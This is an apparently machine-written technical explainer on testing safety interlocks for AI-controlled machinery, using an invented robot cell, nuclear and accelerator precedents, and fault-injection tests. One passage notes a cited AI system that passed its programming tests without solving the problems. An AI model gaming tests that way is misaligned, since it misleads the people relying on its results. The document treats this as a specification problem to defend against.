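# Testing safety interlocks in AI systems whose software behaviour cannot be fully specified

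## What a safety interlock is and how it is tested

A safety interlock is a mechanism that prevents or stops an action when a defined dangerous condition is present. Lifts, refineries, factory machines and particle accelerators all have them. The most familiar kind is a switch on a machine's guard that cuts the power when someone opens the guard and keeps the machine from starting again until the guard is back in place. *Machine Safeguarding*, a training page from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), gives the example of a picker, a textile machine with a guard over its beater that cannot be raised while the machine runs. The page adds that putting the guard back should not by itself restart the machine. Otherwise, on a machine large enough to walk into, a door that swung shut behind a worker would start the machinery with the worker inside.

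### Sensor, logic and stopping device

In the simplest door interlock, one switch does everything. Larger interlocks have three parts, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) defines. That document is India's unchanged adoption of the 2003 edition of IEC 61511-1, the international standard for process plants. The sensor, such as a pressure transmitter or position switch, measures a condition. The logic, which may be a few relays or a programmable controller, determines from its inputs whether to act. The stopping device, which the standard calls the "final element", carries out the physical action, such as closing a valve or opening a power switch. An input path runs from a sensor or button to the logic, and an output path runs from the logic to a stopping device.

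A safety function is one complete protective action, from the condition that triggers it to the safe state it must reach. "When the guard opens, cut the motor's power" is not quite complete, because a heavy blade keeps spinning after the power is cut. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, also includes stopping the moving parts in its description of an interlocked guard. One interlock system may carry out dozens of safety functions that share the same logic and sometimes the same valve.

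A demand is an occasion when the interlock is needed, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the interlock does not act then. A safety function needs all three of its parts to work, so their probabilities of failure add up, and a function with excellent logic is still unreliable if its valve sticks. Goteti's *How and When Do I Validate, Proof Test and Re-Validate My SIS* sets out this calculation for chemical plants. Process engineers sort functions into four safety integrity levels by their probability of failure on demand. Level 1 allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100, and level 4 allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

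The safe state is the condition that the system must reach when the interlock acts. Usually it is power off. Carrone, in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, describes how particle accelerators use interlocks that need energy to let the machine run, so that a power cut or a broken wire has the same effect as a demand. But power off is not always safe. The Bureau of Indian Standards text allows for processes that must pass through several intermediate states before they reach the final safe state, and for others that are safe only while they are continuously controlled. A walking robot is in the second group because it falls over if it loses power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies the methods of machinery safety to such robots as far as possible, and calls the boundary where those methods stop working the "fail-passive gap".

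### Where the AI sits

AI can stand in three different relations to an interlock, and the testing problem changes with each.

In the simplest arrangement, an AI controls a machine's movements, and a conventional interlock, such as a door switch, cuts the power when the door opens, regardless of what movement the AI has chosen or why. Process plants have worked this way for decades, with an ordinary control system to run the plant and a separate safety system to stop it. Here the AI takes the place of the ordinary control system.

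A trained model, meaning software that learned its behaviour from data, can also serve as the interlock's sensor or logic, usually to detect people in a camera's images. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, discusses a draft international report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that ranks uses of AI by their possible influence on a safety function. The draft ranks AI inside the function among the highly critical uses, and AI that only helps engineers develop the function lower. KAN objects that this ranking ignores how dangerous the whole machine is. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, EU law requires an outside body to assess safety components that rely on machine learning and whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving". Only six categories of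 machinery face this compulsory assessment. The wording leaves some room for dispute about whether it covers a model that stops learning before delivery.

Finally, the interlock can act on the AI service itself. The hazard is then what the software does over a network, and in the safe state it no longer runs or no longer has access. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) compare such an emergency shutdown to refinery safety systems. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

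### Three senses of "not fully specified"

Engineers test a safety interlock by comparing the equipment with a written safety requirements specification, which lists every safety function. This method is harder to apply to AI software for three separate reasons, which tend to be grouped together under the phrase "not fully specified".

"Cannot be fully specified" can mean that nobody wrote down the right behaviour for every case. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from an international conference, explain why this is hard for general-purpose AI. The same laboratory protocol can serve harmless or harmful biology, and a user can split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. The rules that do exist have loopholes. One system they describe passed the tests that scored its programming without solving the problems. These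 gaps are in the specification that people wrote, so reading the code would not close them.

The phrase "cannot be fully specified" can also mean that the behaviour was learned and nobody can work it out by reading the code. Engineers usually write interlock logic in deliberately restricted languages, such as ladder diagrams, in which a reader can trace the line from the door switch to the power switch, but a trained model has no such line. According to KAN, a deep-learning system is too complex for anyone to describe in full. Even when the requirement is clear ("signal when a person is in the room"), nobody can confirm by inspection that the model meets it.

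There may also be too many possible inputs to list. Four on-off signals have only 16 combinations, so a technician can test them all. A small greyscale picture of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has 256 to the power of 307,200 possible versions, a number with about 740,000 digits. This problem is older than AI and also affects programs whose code is easy to read, because a single 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible values.

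Where a conventional interlock surrounds a machine run by AI, all three difficulties may affect the controller but none affects the interlock, provided that the two really are separate. A trained model inside the interlock brings in the unreadable behaviour and the endless inputs, and sometimes the missing definition as well. For example, it is not obvious whether an arm reaching through a gap in the fence counts as "a person in the room". For an AI service, the missing definition is the first problem. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the incidents that could trigger a government order include a system pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend, and no switch detects that.

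### Random and systematic faults

A random fault comes from wear or chance in hardware, such as a communication module that dies after installation or relay contacts that weld together. A systematic fault comes from a mistake in specification, design, code or training. Goteti gives two examples from logic cabinets, a 24-volt output module in a slot that needed a 120-volt one, and a program that trips the plant on a signal from one of two sensors when the requirement was two of three. A practical way to tell the two kinds apart is to make a like-for-like repair, which removes a random fault but not a systematic one.

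Random faults have rates, and engineers can calculate with them. Suppose that dangerous hidden faults arise at a rate λ per hour and that a test finds and clears them every T hours. A fault can arise at any moment between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval, and

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

where PFD is the probability of failure on demand. (A second term covers faults that the equipment's own diagnostics catch within seconds, and is usually negligible.) Goteti works through a logic unit with 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous faults per hour, of which diagnostics catch 99%. That leaves a λ of 1.25 × 10⁻⁹, and with a test every ten years, or 87,600 hours, the formula gives about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 18,000 demands. Goteti prints 1.09 × 10⁻⁴, apparently because the division by two dropped out of the arithmetic. The slip errs on the cautious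 side, but it moves the unit from the level 4 range to the level 3 range.

That calculation does not cover errors in the program. The Bureau of Indian Standards text states that systematic failures have no statistical rate, because nobody can easily predict the events that lead to them. Carrone points out that all software faults are systematic, since software does not wear out, and gives the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 as an example. The rocket carried two identical guidance units, one active and one on standby. Both ran software from the older Ariane 4, and both failed when converting a 64-bit number to a 16-bit format that could not hold it. The standby unit shut down first, the active one followed 72 milliseconds later, and the rocket broke up about 39 seconds into its flight sequence. Duplicate hardware is the standard protection against random faults, but it did not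 help here because both units contained the same mistake. Two copies of one person-detecting model processing the same image would have the same weakness.

### The tests, in order

A system must pass an acceptance test before the buyer takes delivery. The factory acceptance test comes first and checks, before the logic leaves the supplier, whether it meets the written requirements with its program loaded. Engineers test one defined version of the logic by feeding in signals and comparing the outputs with the requirements, and they also test the unit with faults present. The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends this test but does not require it. The test's main advantage is that mistakes are easier to correct before installation.

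During commissioning, technicians bring the installed system into service and check that everything is in place, connected and working. Much of the work is routine, such as checking the earthing and power supplies, calibrating the instruments, and removing the packing and the transport stops that held moving parts still in transit.

Validation then checks whether the installed interlock meets all its written safety requirements. Many engineers call it the site acceptance test. It covers start-up, normal running, shutdown and maintenance, as well as abnormal conditions such as a sensor reading outside its possible range or a loss of electricity or compressed air. After the tests, somebody has to remove every bypass and artificial signal the testers set up before the hazard is present. Song and colleagues use the word "validation" differently, to mean checking that the specification itself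 is what people need. They use "verification" to mean checking that the system meets the specification, so an interlock engineer's validation is close to an AI researcher's verification.

Once the system is in service, proof tests check for hidden faults that have arisen since the last test. The interval between proof tests is the T in the formula above. Revalidation follows a change and checks whether the altered interlock meets its requirements, which may have changed too. The 2003 text calls for plant operators to have procedures for revalidation, but the standards do not define it, so Goteti had to supply a definition.

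At most of these stages, testers can choose between a path check and a function test. A path check shows that one signal reaches the logic or one command reaches its device. It will find a broken wire but generally not a programming error. A function test creates the triggering condition and confirms that the whole protective action follows.

### An invented robot cell

In a hypothetical robot cell, an arm packs parts inside a fence with two doors. A trained model, the AI controller, chooses the arm's movements from pictures of the parts and an operator's written instructions. A separate interlock has four inputs and two outputs.

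| Signal | Device | While the robot may move | On a demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | Switch on door 1 | Door closed | Door opens |
| Input 2 | Switch on door 2 | Door closed | Door opens |
| Input 3 | Emergency-stop button | Not pressed | Someone presses it |
| Input 4 | Camera system | Signals "no person present" | Signal disappears |
| Output A | Power switch A | Closed | Opens |
| Output B | Power switch B | Closed | Opens |

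The interlock's logic is a short conventional program. It allows movement in only one of the 16 combinations of inputs, when both doors are closed, nobody has pressed the button and the camera system reports an empty cell. For any other combination, it opens both power switches, which are wired in series on the robot's supply so that either can stop the robot if the other has welded shut. The arm stands on a fixed base and its brakes clamp when the power goes, so its safe state is power off. By design, the AI controller cannot operate either switch. Each input has to supply a signal continuously for the robot to move, so a cut cable has the same effect as an open door. After the doors are closed again, the arm restarts only when an operator gives a separate start command.

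The camera system is there to detect anyone still inside when the doors close, which the door switches cannot do. The button is for a bystander who sees trouble coming. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that machinery standards treat an emergency stop as a supplement to other protection. The doors and the button make up a conventional interlock around a machine run by AI. The camera system uses a trained model, separate from the AI controller, to judge whether each picture shows an empty cell. The cell has four safety functions, one for each input, and each of them stops the arm.

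## Testing input and output paths versus testing each function

The robot cell has six signals and four safety functions, and a technician can organise its tests around either. The cell needs six path checks, each covering one signal, or four function tests, each covering one protective action.

### Six path checks

The arm can stay switched off while the technicians check the input paths. One stands at door 1 while the other watches a screen that shows each input as the logic receives it. With the door closed, input 1 should read "on". When the door opens, input 1 should change to "off" and the other three inputs should stay the same. Checking the other three helps find crossed cables. If the installer had swapped the cables of the two doors, the robot would still stop for either door, so a function test would not reveal the swap. But a technician who later bypassed door 1 for a repair would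 disable the interlock on door 2 instead.

They do the same at door 2, press and release the emergency-stop button, and then have someone walk into the cell and out again while they watch input 4. That last check shows only that the camera system's signal reaches the logic. Testing whether the model detects a person in every corner and posture is a much larger task.

For the output paths, the testers override the program from the screen and switch off output A, leaving B on. The two power switches are in series, so a meter on the arm's supply should now read zero. The testers then restore A and repeat the check with B. A path passes if only the commanded device moved.

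Engineers often call a test of the input and output paths a loop check. *PSS0 Verification and Validation Procedure* (2018), from the European Spallation Source, an accelerator laboratory in Sweden, lists the points to verify: each unit connects to its assigned unit, the input card reads the right kind of signal (current or voltage), and the network protocol and polarity are correct. These points all concern wiring and configuration, so a technician could verify all of them on a cell whose stop rule was blank.

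### One function test, and the table behind it

The function test for door 1 begins with the cell in normal operation, with both doors closed, nobody inside, and the AI controller moving the arm through a packing cycle. When the tester opens door 1, both power switches should open, the brakes should clamp and the arm should stop. After the tester closes the door, the arm should stay still until an operator gives the start command.

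The US Department of Energy, which oversees many accelerators, recommends in its safety guide (DOE, 2005) a check sheet with a separate tick for each response the tester observes. The guide also calls for testing the stopping devices in their operating configuration, which here means with the arm under power. USPAS's *Controlling Risks* (2012), slides from the U.S. Particle Accelerator School, also calls for the restart check.

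During the test, the AI controller should still be commanding movement when the door opens. If the controller has its own routine that pauses the arm for an open door, the arm will stop even if the interlock has failed, and a tester who watches only the arm will record a pass. The operator of the Fermi 2 nuclear reactor in Michigan found a similar problem in a test procedure in 1994. According to *Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits* (1996), a letter from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to every reactor licensee, two different signals could start the plant's emergency cooling water, and the procedure did not distinguish which one had done so.

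The list of function tests comes from a cause-and-effect table, which has causes in rows, actions in columns, and a cross wherever a cause must produce an action.

| Cause | Open power switch A | Open power switch B | Stay stopped until a start command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 opens | X | X | X |
| Door 2 opens | X | X | X |
| Someone presses the emergency stop | X | X | X |
| Camera system's "no person present" signal disappears | X | X | X |

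Each row is one function test and each cross is one tick on the check sheet, so the cell has four tests and 12 ticks. *Cause and Effect Matrix*, a 2018 international standard, sets out a common format for such tables so that engineers from different disciplines can exchange them. The standard does not cover complex or sequential logic. The last column of the cell's table fits this format poorly, because whether the arm may move depends on earlier events as well as present inputs.

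Large plants have the opposite problem of too many crosses. Marszal, in *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast*, a series by a process-safety consultant, describes tables in which almost every input triggers almost every output, sometimes 100 actions for one sensor. Most of these actions only bring the plant to an orderly stop. The safety function includes only the "minimum and sufficient" actions that prevent the particular accident. In a gas-fired heater, closing the two fuel valves is part of the function, but opening the vent between them is not. A tester would still check all three, but would treat a stuck vent as a maintenance job and only a fuel valve that stays open as a failure of the interlock.

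### Counting the combinations

Four single-cause tests do not cover everything the logic might do. For example, a programming mistake could make two open doors cancel each other out, so that the robot stops when either door opens but runs when both are open. All four tests would still pass. More generally, four on/off inputs have 16 combinations, so 65,536 different rules could link them to one power switch. Watching the cell run normally and then doing the four tests settles five of the 16 combinations. That leaves 2,048 rules that fit the results, only one of which is correct.

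With only four inputs, the tester can try all 16 combinations. The robot should run in one and stop in the other 15. Returning to the healthy combination after each stop also shows whether the robot waits for its start command. At two minutes per combination, the tests take about half an hour. They are exhaustive as long as the logic depends only on the current values of its four inputs and whether someone has given the start command since the last stop. If it also depends on a hidden timer or counter, these tests could miss a fault.

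Each added input adds one path check and one function test, but it doubles the number of combinations.

| On/off inputs | Path checks (with two outputs) | Single-cause function tests | Input combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 32 |
| 10 | 12 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 22 | 20 | 1,048,576 |

A tutorial from the US standards institute, NIST (2019), uses the ten-input case as an example. At two minutes per test, the 20-input case would take four years of testing around the clock.

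Accelerator laboratories have long had protection systems with too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. At CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, the Safe Machine Parameters Controller reports whether conditions are safe for sending beam into the Large Hadron Collider. *Testing Digital Electronic Protection Systems*, by Gabourin and Garcia Muñoz, lists its inputs as 428 bits from hardware and software connections and 82 settings of 32 bits each, or 3,052 bits in total. The number of possible input combinations, 2 to the power of 3,052, has 919 digits, even without counting differences in timing. The engineers also could not test the controller fully in place, because it depends on equipment spread over two accelerators, so they built a test bench that imitates all of that equipment.

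They reduce the work in three ways. To test one output, they vary only the inputs that are supposed to affect it. They test complicated functions in stages and confirm the intermediate results first. Where an output depends on a threshold, they always test the threshold and the value one above it, plus one random value from each side.

The controller's "setup beam" output is a flag that is true when the beam is too weak to damage equipment if it goes astray. The controller receives two measurements of the beam's intensity, each with a signal indicating whether the measurement is valid. The flag may be true only if both measurements are valid and both are below a threshold. This rule has the same form as the robot cell's, with four conditions that must all hold, so testing it takes 16 cases and some care around the threshold, rather than a huge range of intensity values.

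Because the bench draws some values at random, the engineers cannot write down the expected results beforehand. Instead, the bench includes a "virtual" controller, a second program they wrote from the same specification. It calculates what the real device should output every millisecond, and the bench compares the two outputs. A full run takes more than five hours. The bench spends most of that time waiting for the real hardware to refresh its readings, as the virtual controller needs only 20 minutes.

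These savings depend on the specification. It determines which inputs should matter, so if a programming mistake has given some other input an effect, the bench may never vary that input. If the specification is wrong, the real and virtual controllers will produce the same wrong output. Gabourin and Garcia Muñoz got some protection by developing the tests in parallel with the device, without regard to how it was built. This exposed ambiguities in the specification, and the team rewrote it in formal logic so that it had only one reading.

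### A door missing from the stop rule

Suppose the programmer of the robot cell left door 2 out of the stop rule. The switch works, the cable is sound, and input 2 changes on the screen whenever the door moves, so all six path checks pass. But the function test fails, because the arm keeps packing when the tester opens door 2.

Only one of the 16 combinations exposes this fault: door 2 open and everything else healthy. If a tester has propped door 1 open for convenience, the arm will stay still when they open door 2, whether or not the fault is present.

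The comparison can also be made without the robot. The patent *System and method for verifying the safety logic* describes how to derive a cause-and-effect table from the program and compare it with the table that states the requirements. In this case, the row for door 2 in the derived table would be empty.

Goteti's voting error is another kind of programming mistake, in which the program trips on one of two sensors although the plant needed two of three. Suppose the sensors are P, Q and R, and the program responds to P or Q. Any two of the three include P or Q, so the faulty program trips whenever the correct one would. It passes path checks and every function test in which the tester raises two sensors. The error appears only if the tester raises P alone or Q alone, because the plant then shuts down when it should keep running.

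That fault errs on the side of stopping, but it still needs fixing. Goteti lists excessive false trips as one of the usual reasons for modifying an interlock, and the Department of Energy guide warns that users will disregard a system that is out of proportion to the hazard. A function test should therefore include cases in which the interlock should do nothing. Goteti also recommends repeating the voting test with a sensor bypassed and again with a sensor failed, since either condition may change the number of votes needed.

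### A broken cable behind a simulated input

It is often easier to test the logic without walking to the door. The technician unplugs door 2's cable at the cabinet, plugs in a switch box that supplies the "door closed" signal, starts the robot and flicks the switch to remove the signal. The robot stops and the function test passes, even though the cable is broken somewhere under the floor, because the test bypasses it.

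In this cell, a broken cable is only a nuisance, because once the technician plugs it back in, the robot will not start. A crushed cable, in which the two conductors touch, is dangerous because it gives the logic a permanent "door closed" signal. The simulated test passes with either fault. A path check finds both, as does a function test that starts with someone opening the real door. Goteti likewise advises process plants to raise the reading at the sensing device if possible, and to avoid injecting the signal electronically further along.

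Factory tests usually can't include the input and output paths. Marszal says in another episode that 99 times out of 100 the factory acceptance test covers only the logic, and the ESS procedure specifies the final hardware "without the original sensor and actuators". The cable and the switch can be tested only after the equipment reaches the site.

Testing an interlock in two halves creates a similar gap if the halves do not overlap. At Fermi 2, one procedure covered the instrument side of a pump's starting circuit and another covered the electrical side, but neither covered the conductors that joined the two sides. The NRC's *Inadequate Testing of Relay Contacts in Safety-Related Logic Systems* (1988) describes another such gap, which inspectors found at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. Technicians blocked or isolated certain relay contacts during the first phase of a test and bypassed the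 same contacts during the second, so neither phase exercised them, although the plant's rules defined the test as one of "all relays and contacts". The remedy was a programme to test the whole chain from the sensor to the device it operates.

It is less clear how much harm these gaps did. In its 1996 letter, the regulator judged that the portions omitted from testing were probably very small, and it knew of no case in which a gap had left a safety system unavailable during a real event. But in most cases the circuits had passed their required tests, so nobody had a reason to look for gaps. Detroit Edison, which ran Fermi 2, found its first gap while reviewing paperwork.

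### A power switch stuck closed

Suppose the contacts of power switch A have welded shut. The tester opens door 1, the logic commands both switches to open, B opens, and the arm stops. The same happens for door 2, the button and the camera system. If the tester checks only that the arm stops, all four function tests pass, and so do all 16 combinations.

The path check on output A finds the fault because the check leaves B closed, so the meter still shows full voltage after the command to A. A function test can also find the fault if the check sheet has a separate tick for each switch and the tester can see each switch's position.

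The second switch is there to cover this fault, so the fault does no harm until B also sticks. Suppose that each switch sticks once in 1,000 demands, independently of the other. Two working switches fail together once in a million demands. With A already welded, the cell fails once in 1,000, though it behaves as before until B sticks. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, includes redundant channels in its examples of what periodic tests fail to reveal. Fermi 2 also had this problem. Its emergency diesel generators could receive a start signal by several parallel routes, and the procedures did not test each route separately.

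### A fault that appears only in maintenance mode

Finally, suppose that the supplier's program has a maintenance mode that the cell's documents do not mention. A technician can turn it on from a laptop, and someone could leave it on by accident. While it is on, the program ignores the doors. Every path check still passes, because the signals arrive as usual. All four function tests and all 16 combinations also pass, because the testers ran them in normal mode. The mode is in effect a fifth input, so the testers have tried only 16 of 32 combinations.

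A well-known way to find software faults that need two conditions at once is to choose a small set of tests in which every pair of input values occurs at least once. For ten on/off inputs, six well-chosen tests do this, compared with 1,024 for all combinations. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* supports this approach, reporting that in studies from 1999 to 2004, one or two conditions were enough to cause most software failures, and nearly all failures involved no more than six.

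This method can miss faults in an interlock. The test that pairs "door 2 open" with "maintenance mode on" may also have the emergency stop pressed. If it does, the robot stops because of the button and the fault stays hidden. When any one cause is enough to stop the machine, each cause can mask the others. Repeating the four single-cause tests in each mode, with everything else healthy, is safer and takes eight tests instead of 32, but the tester has to know that the mode exists.

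### Black-box and white-box testing

The faults in the door 2 rule and the maintenance mode are both mistakes in the program, and they call for different ways of choosing tests. In black-box testing, as the USPAS slides define it, the tester chooses test data from the requirements specification, without regard to how the engineers built the system. In white-box testing, the tester chooses them from knowledge of its internal workings. (Process engineers also use "black box" for a piece of equipment within the system, such as a motor starter, that they test only by switching its signal on and off.)

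Every function test so far has been black-box, because it came from a row of the table. That is why the tests found the missing door. A white-box tester who exercised every line of the program would have missed it, since no line dealt with door 2. The USPAS slides note that white-box testing "does not account for errors caused by omissions". Black-box tests would miss the maintenance mode, because the table has no row for it, but anybody reading the program will come across the branch that skips the doors and can write a test that switches it on. The 2005 Department of Energy guide recommends both kinds of testing for interlocks that rely on software.

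The regulator also responded to the nuclear cases with a white-box method, applied to wiring. It asked every licensee to compare the circuit drawings with the test procedures and confirm that the tests covered every part of the circuits, including parallel branches, bypasses and inhibiting circuits.

Neither kind of testing finds a requirement that nobody wrote. The cell's four safety functions deal only with people going in. If the arm lets go of a part in the middle of a fast swing, the part may fly over the fence. The black-box tests pass because the specification omits this case, and the white-box tests pass because the programmer worked from that specification. The analyst has to find the omission in the hazard analysis, before the specification is written. With a conventional controller, the analyst could check the programmed movements for a dangerous throw. The AI controller chooses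 its movements as it goes, so the analyst has to assume that any movement the arm can physically make might happen.

Testers can go a little beyond the specification. DOE's *Accelerator Facility Safety Implementation Guide* (2014) calls for them to verify each documented safety function and, where possible, to check that the interlock protects people against likely improper actions. At the robot cell, a tester might tape a door switch closed, or have one person restart the arm at door 1 while another stands at an open door 2. Such a trial may reveal a requirement missing from the specification, but only if the tester thinks to try it.

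### Which method finds which fault

| Fault | Path checks | Function tests from the real device | Function tests with simulated inputs | White-box tests of the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door cables swapped | Yes | No | No | No |
| Door cable broken or crushed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Door 2 missing from the stop rule | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two open doors cancel out | No | Only with all 16 combinations | Only with all 16 combinations | Yes |
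| One-of-two voting instead of two-of-three | No | Only if each sensor is raised alone | Only if each sensor is raised alone | Yes |
| Power switch A stuck closed | Yes | Only if each switch has its own tick | Only if each switch has its own tick | No |
| Doors ignored in maintenance mode | No | Only if repeated in that mode | Only if repeated in that mode | Yes |
| Requirement never written | No | No | No | No |

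If a laboratory could use only one method, the best choice would be function tests that start from the real device, because only they show that opening a door stops the robot. But these tests miss faults masked by redundancy, and those faults accumulate.

CERN's experience with a new version of its beam interlock, the system that can order the beams out of its accelerators, supports doing both. The project involves more than 3,000 circuit boards and more than 120,000 lines of firmware and supporting scripts. *Testing Aspects of the CERN Beam Interlock System Prior to Installation*, by Colinet, Bolton and colleagues, describes benches that test boards electrically and a separate platform that runs the assembled system through scenarios for 108 hours a week. The benches found bad solder joints and damaged connectors. The platform found design errors, including rare events that would probably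 have gone unnoticed in shorter tests. The team concluded that it needed both kinds of test. The engineers were describing their own programme, but each set of defects would be hard to find with the other kind of test, because a scenario test is a slow way to look for a bad joint and a single board on a bench cannot show how the whole system behaves.

Goteti expects the loop checks to be complete before the function tests begin. If the door 2 test fails before anyone has checked the cell's paths, the cause might be the switch, the cable, the input card, the program or the power switches. If all six path checks have passed, the program is the most likely cause. For the robot cell, the path checks and all 16 combinations fit into an afternoon, and each extra operating mode adds another round of combinations. Function tests that start at the real doors, button and camera also let a tester time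 how long the arm takes to stop.

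## Testing the complete interlock on site

The robot cell's program may have passed all 16 input combinations at the factory, but nobody there has seen a door stop the arm, because the supplier tested a cabinet with simulated signals. Only the site has the real cables, the sunlight that falls across the camera's view, the neighbouring machines on the same electrical supply, and the brakes that must halt a loaded arm. According to the guidance volume that accompanies the Bureau of Indian Standards text, testers can finish the last stage of testing, with the intended devices, surroundings and operating procedures, only on the installed system.

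Under the same guidance, a team can skip the program tests on site if the validation plan provided for that, the factory test compared the program with the safety requirements, and the installed version is identical to the one that passed. The team should still look for damage from transit and check the connections, the safety functions and the operator's display. It should also run the equivalent of a proof test, because testing the logic and the field equipment separately "does not equal a complete end-to-end proof test". At the cell, testing all 16 combinations takes half an hour, so skipping them would save little time.

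### Wiring first, live hazard last

*Verification and Validation of the ESS Machine Protection System of Systems (MP-SoS)*, by Nordt, Carroll and colleagues, describes an order for site tests at the European Spallation Source (ESS). Each team that owns a connected system, such as the vacuum valves, first tests its own part, and the interlock team checks that the test plan covers the protection function. The teams then check the cabling and signals between their systems. Next, the interlock team tests its own hardware and software together, including with a redundant unit switched off and under heavy data traffic. The last test covers the full chain, from sensor to beam stop, for a subset of the functions, first without beam and then with it.

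Before the integrated tests, a review checks whether the earlier ones are complete. For the first phase of beam commissioning, 97% of the systems were ready, compared with 80% for the second and 20% for the third, although the amount of newly connected equipment had not grown much. The teams had to fix the unready systems during time planned for beam. Nordt and colleagues partly blame the question "are you ready?", which system owners almost always answer with yes. They now recommend detailed checklists of the most basic functions.

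At the robot cell, work starts with the six path checks, while the arm is switched off. Control Design's *Beyond the drawings* (2026), a trade article by a controls engineer, recommends checking each button physically, electrically and in software, because drawings alone are not enough. A drawing may show a button on a 24-volt loop without making clear what the program does when someone presses it. For the emergency stop, a technician would check that the button is within reach and that pressing it opens the contact, trace the wire to input 3, and confirm that the program treats a missing signal as a demand.

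Next come the function tests. The first round can run with the arm's motor cable unplugged beyond the power switches, so that a programming mistake doesn't move the arm. Then the testers reconnect the arm and repeat the tests end to end, with the arm packing at full speed and carrying its heaviest part. DOE's 2005 guide recommends testing the stopping devices in their operating configuration and exercising the system from end to end at least once during the test, for example by opening an entry door and verifying the expected result. DOE replaced that guide in 2014. The current order, DOE's *Safety of Accelerators* (2026), requires an independent readiness review before commissioning or routine operation but does not prescribe the steps of an interlock test.

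Engineers at a 2007 DOE workshop recommended doing the end-to-end test last, though with the qualification "procedure dependant". Their slides, the Accelerator Safety Workshop's *Safety Interlocks Breakout Session* (2007), list this advice under over-testing. Full tests dump power supplies and exercise contactors and relays, which wears them. The order is also safer, because an end-to-end test needs the hazard to be present, and nobody should rely on a door switch until simpler checks have shown that it works. Even then, a colleague should stand at the cell's main isolator, which is separate from the interlock, ready to cut the power by hand.

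The workshop also advised against using "forces" during testing. Forcing a signal overwrites it in the logic's memory, so the program reads "door closed" even when the door is open. Like a simulated signal, a forced one hides faults in the real input, and a forgotten force becomes a hidden bypass. The output path checks are hard to do without forces, because the cell's program always opens both power switches together. A hardware test switch on each output would remove the need for them. Without these switches, the testers should do the output path checks first, write down each force as they set it, and have a second person confirm that none remains before the function tests start.

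### Breaking the interlock on purpose

A normal stop tests the interlock only with all its parts working, so the site tests should also make each part fail in turn. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance recommends, at every safety integrity level, testing the response to failures of the power supply, processor, input hardware, output hardware and communications.

In the power test, the tester switches off the supply to the interlock's cabinet while the arm is moving. Both power switches should open and the brakes should clamp. When the supply returns, the arm should stay still. Switching off the camera alone should remove the "no person present" signal and also stop the arm.

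To imitate a cut cable, the tester unplugs the switch on door 2, and the arm should stop as if the door had opened. To imitate a crushed cable, the tester bridges the two conductors and then opens door 2. The arm keeps moving because of a flaw in the cell's design, so replacing the cable would not help. The usual remedy is a second contact on the door with its own cable, and a program that stops the arm when either contact opens and prevents a restart while one is open and the other closed.

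A frozen camera picture can be worse than no picture. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) compared the two faults in two AI models that steer robot arms from camera pictures. The models completed 28.9% and 51.6% of their tasks when the camera overlooking the scene went black, but only between 5.8% and 9.3% when its picture froze. These figures do not carry over to an interlock, because the models were controllers and the measure was task success. But if an interlock's camera picture freezes while the cell is empty, the model will keep receiving a clear view of an empty cell even after someone enters.

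To test this, testers make the camera system keep replaying one picture while the arm is packing. The arm should stop within the time that the requirements allow, even though nobody has gone in. This requires a check on the age of each picture, and that check needs testing too. *AgriSense* (2026) tested such a check on a simulated greenhouse robot. The check rejected all 52 missing, stale or out-of-step inputs, but it accepted an input with a timestamp in the future and all 64 inputs containing extreme values or values that were not valid numbers. A check that only rejects old pictures will accept one that a faulty clock has dated in the future.

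Tests of late signals need to cover a range of delays, because a system that passes at one delay may fail at a longer one. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that simulated cars completed more than 91% of their routes with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay. At 200 milliseconds, 83% to 100% of runs ended in collisions.

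Testers must also confirm that they injected the fault they intended. *Alpha* (2026) requested camera delays of about 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds in a simulated robot arm, but the stored images did not go back far enough. Every run had the same position error of 2.5 cm, so the runs tested only one fault severity instead of three.

The AI controller is outside the interlock, so the interlock should still work if the controller crashes. To test this, the tester kills the controller's program while the arm is moving and opens door 1, and the arm should stop as usual. In a second version, the program hangs and keeps repeating its last movement command. In a third, the tester floods the network with traffic, as ESS does, in case the controller and the interlock share more equipment than the drawings show. None of the four safety functions covers what the arm should do if the controller crashes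 while the doors are shut. The buyer should decide that before the test, so that the tester knows what result to expect.

A crash of the camera system is more serious, because its signal might stay on. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that stops a robot when its cameras show a person too close. Two small computers run the detection in parallel and exchange a heartbeat, a regular message whose absence means the sender has failed. If one fails, the other maintains protection while it restarts. The design assumes one fault at a time, so a tester should kill each computer in turn and then check what happens when both fail.

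### Bypass and reset

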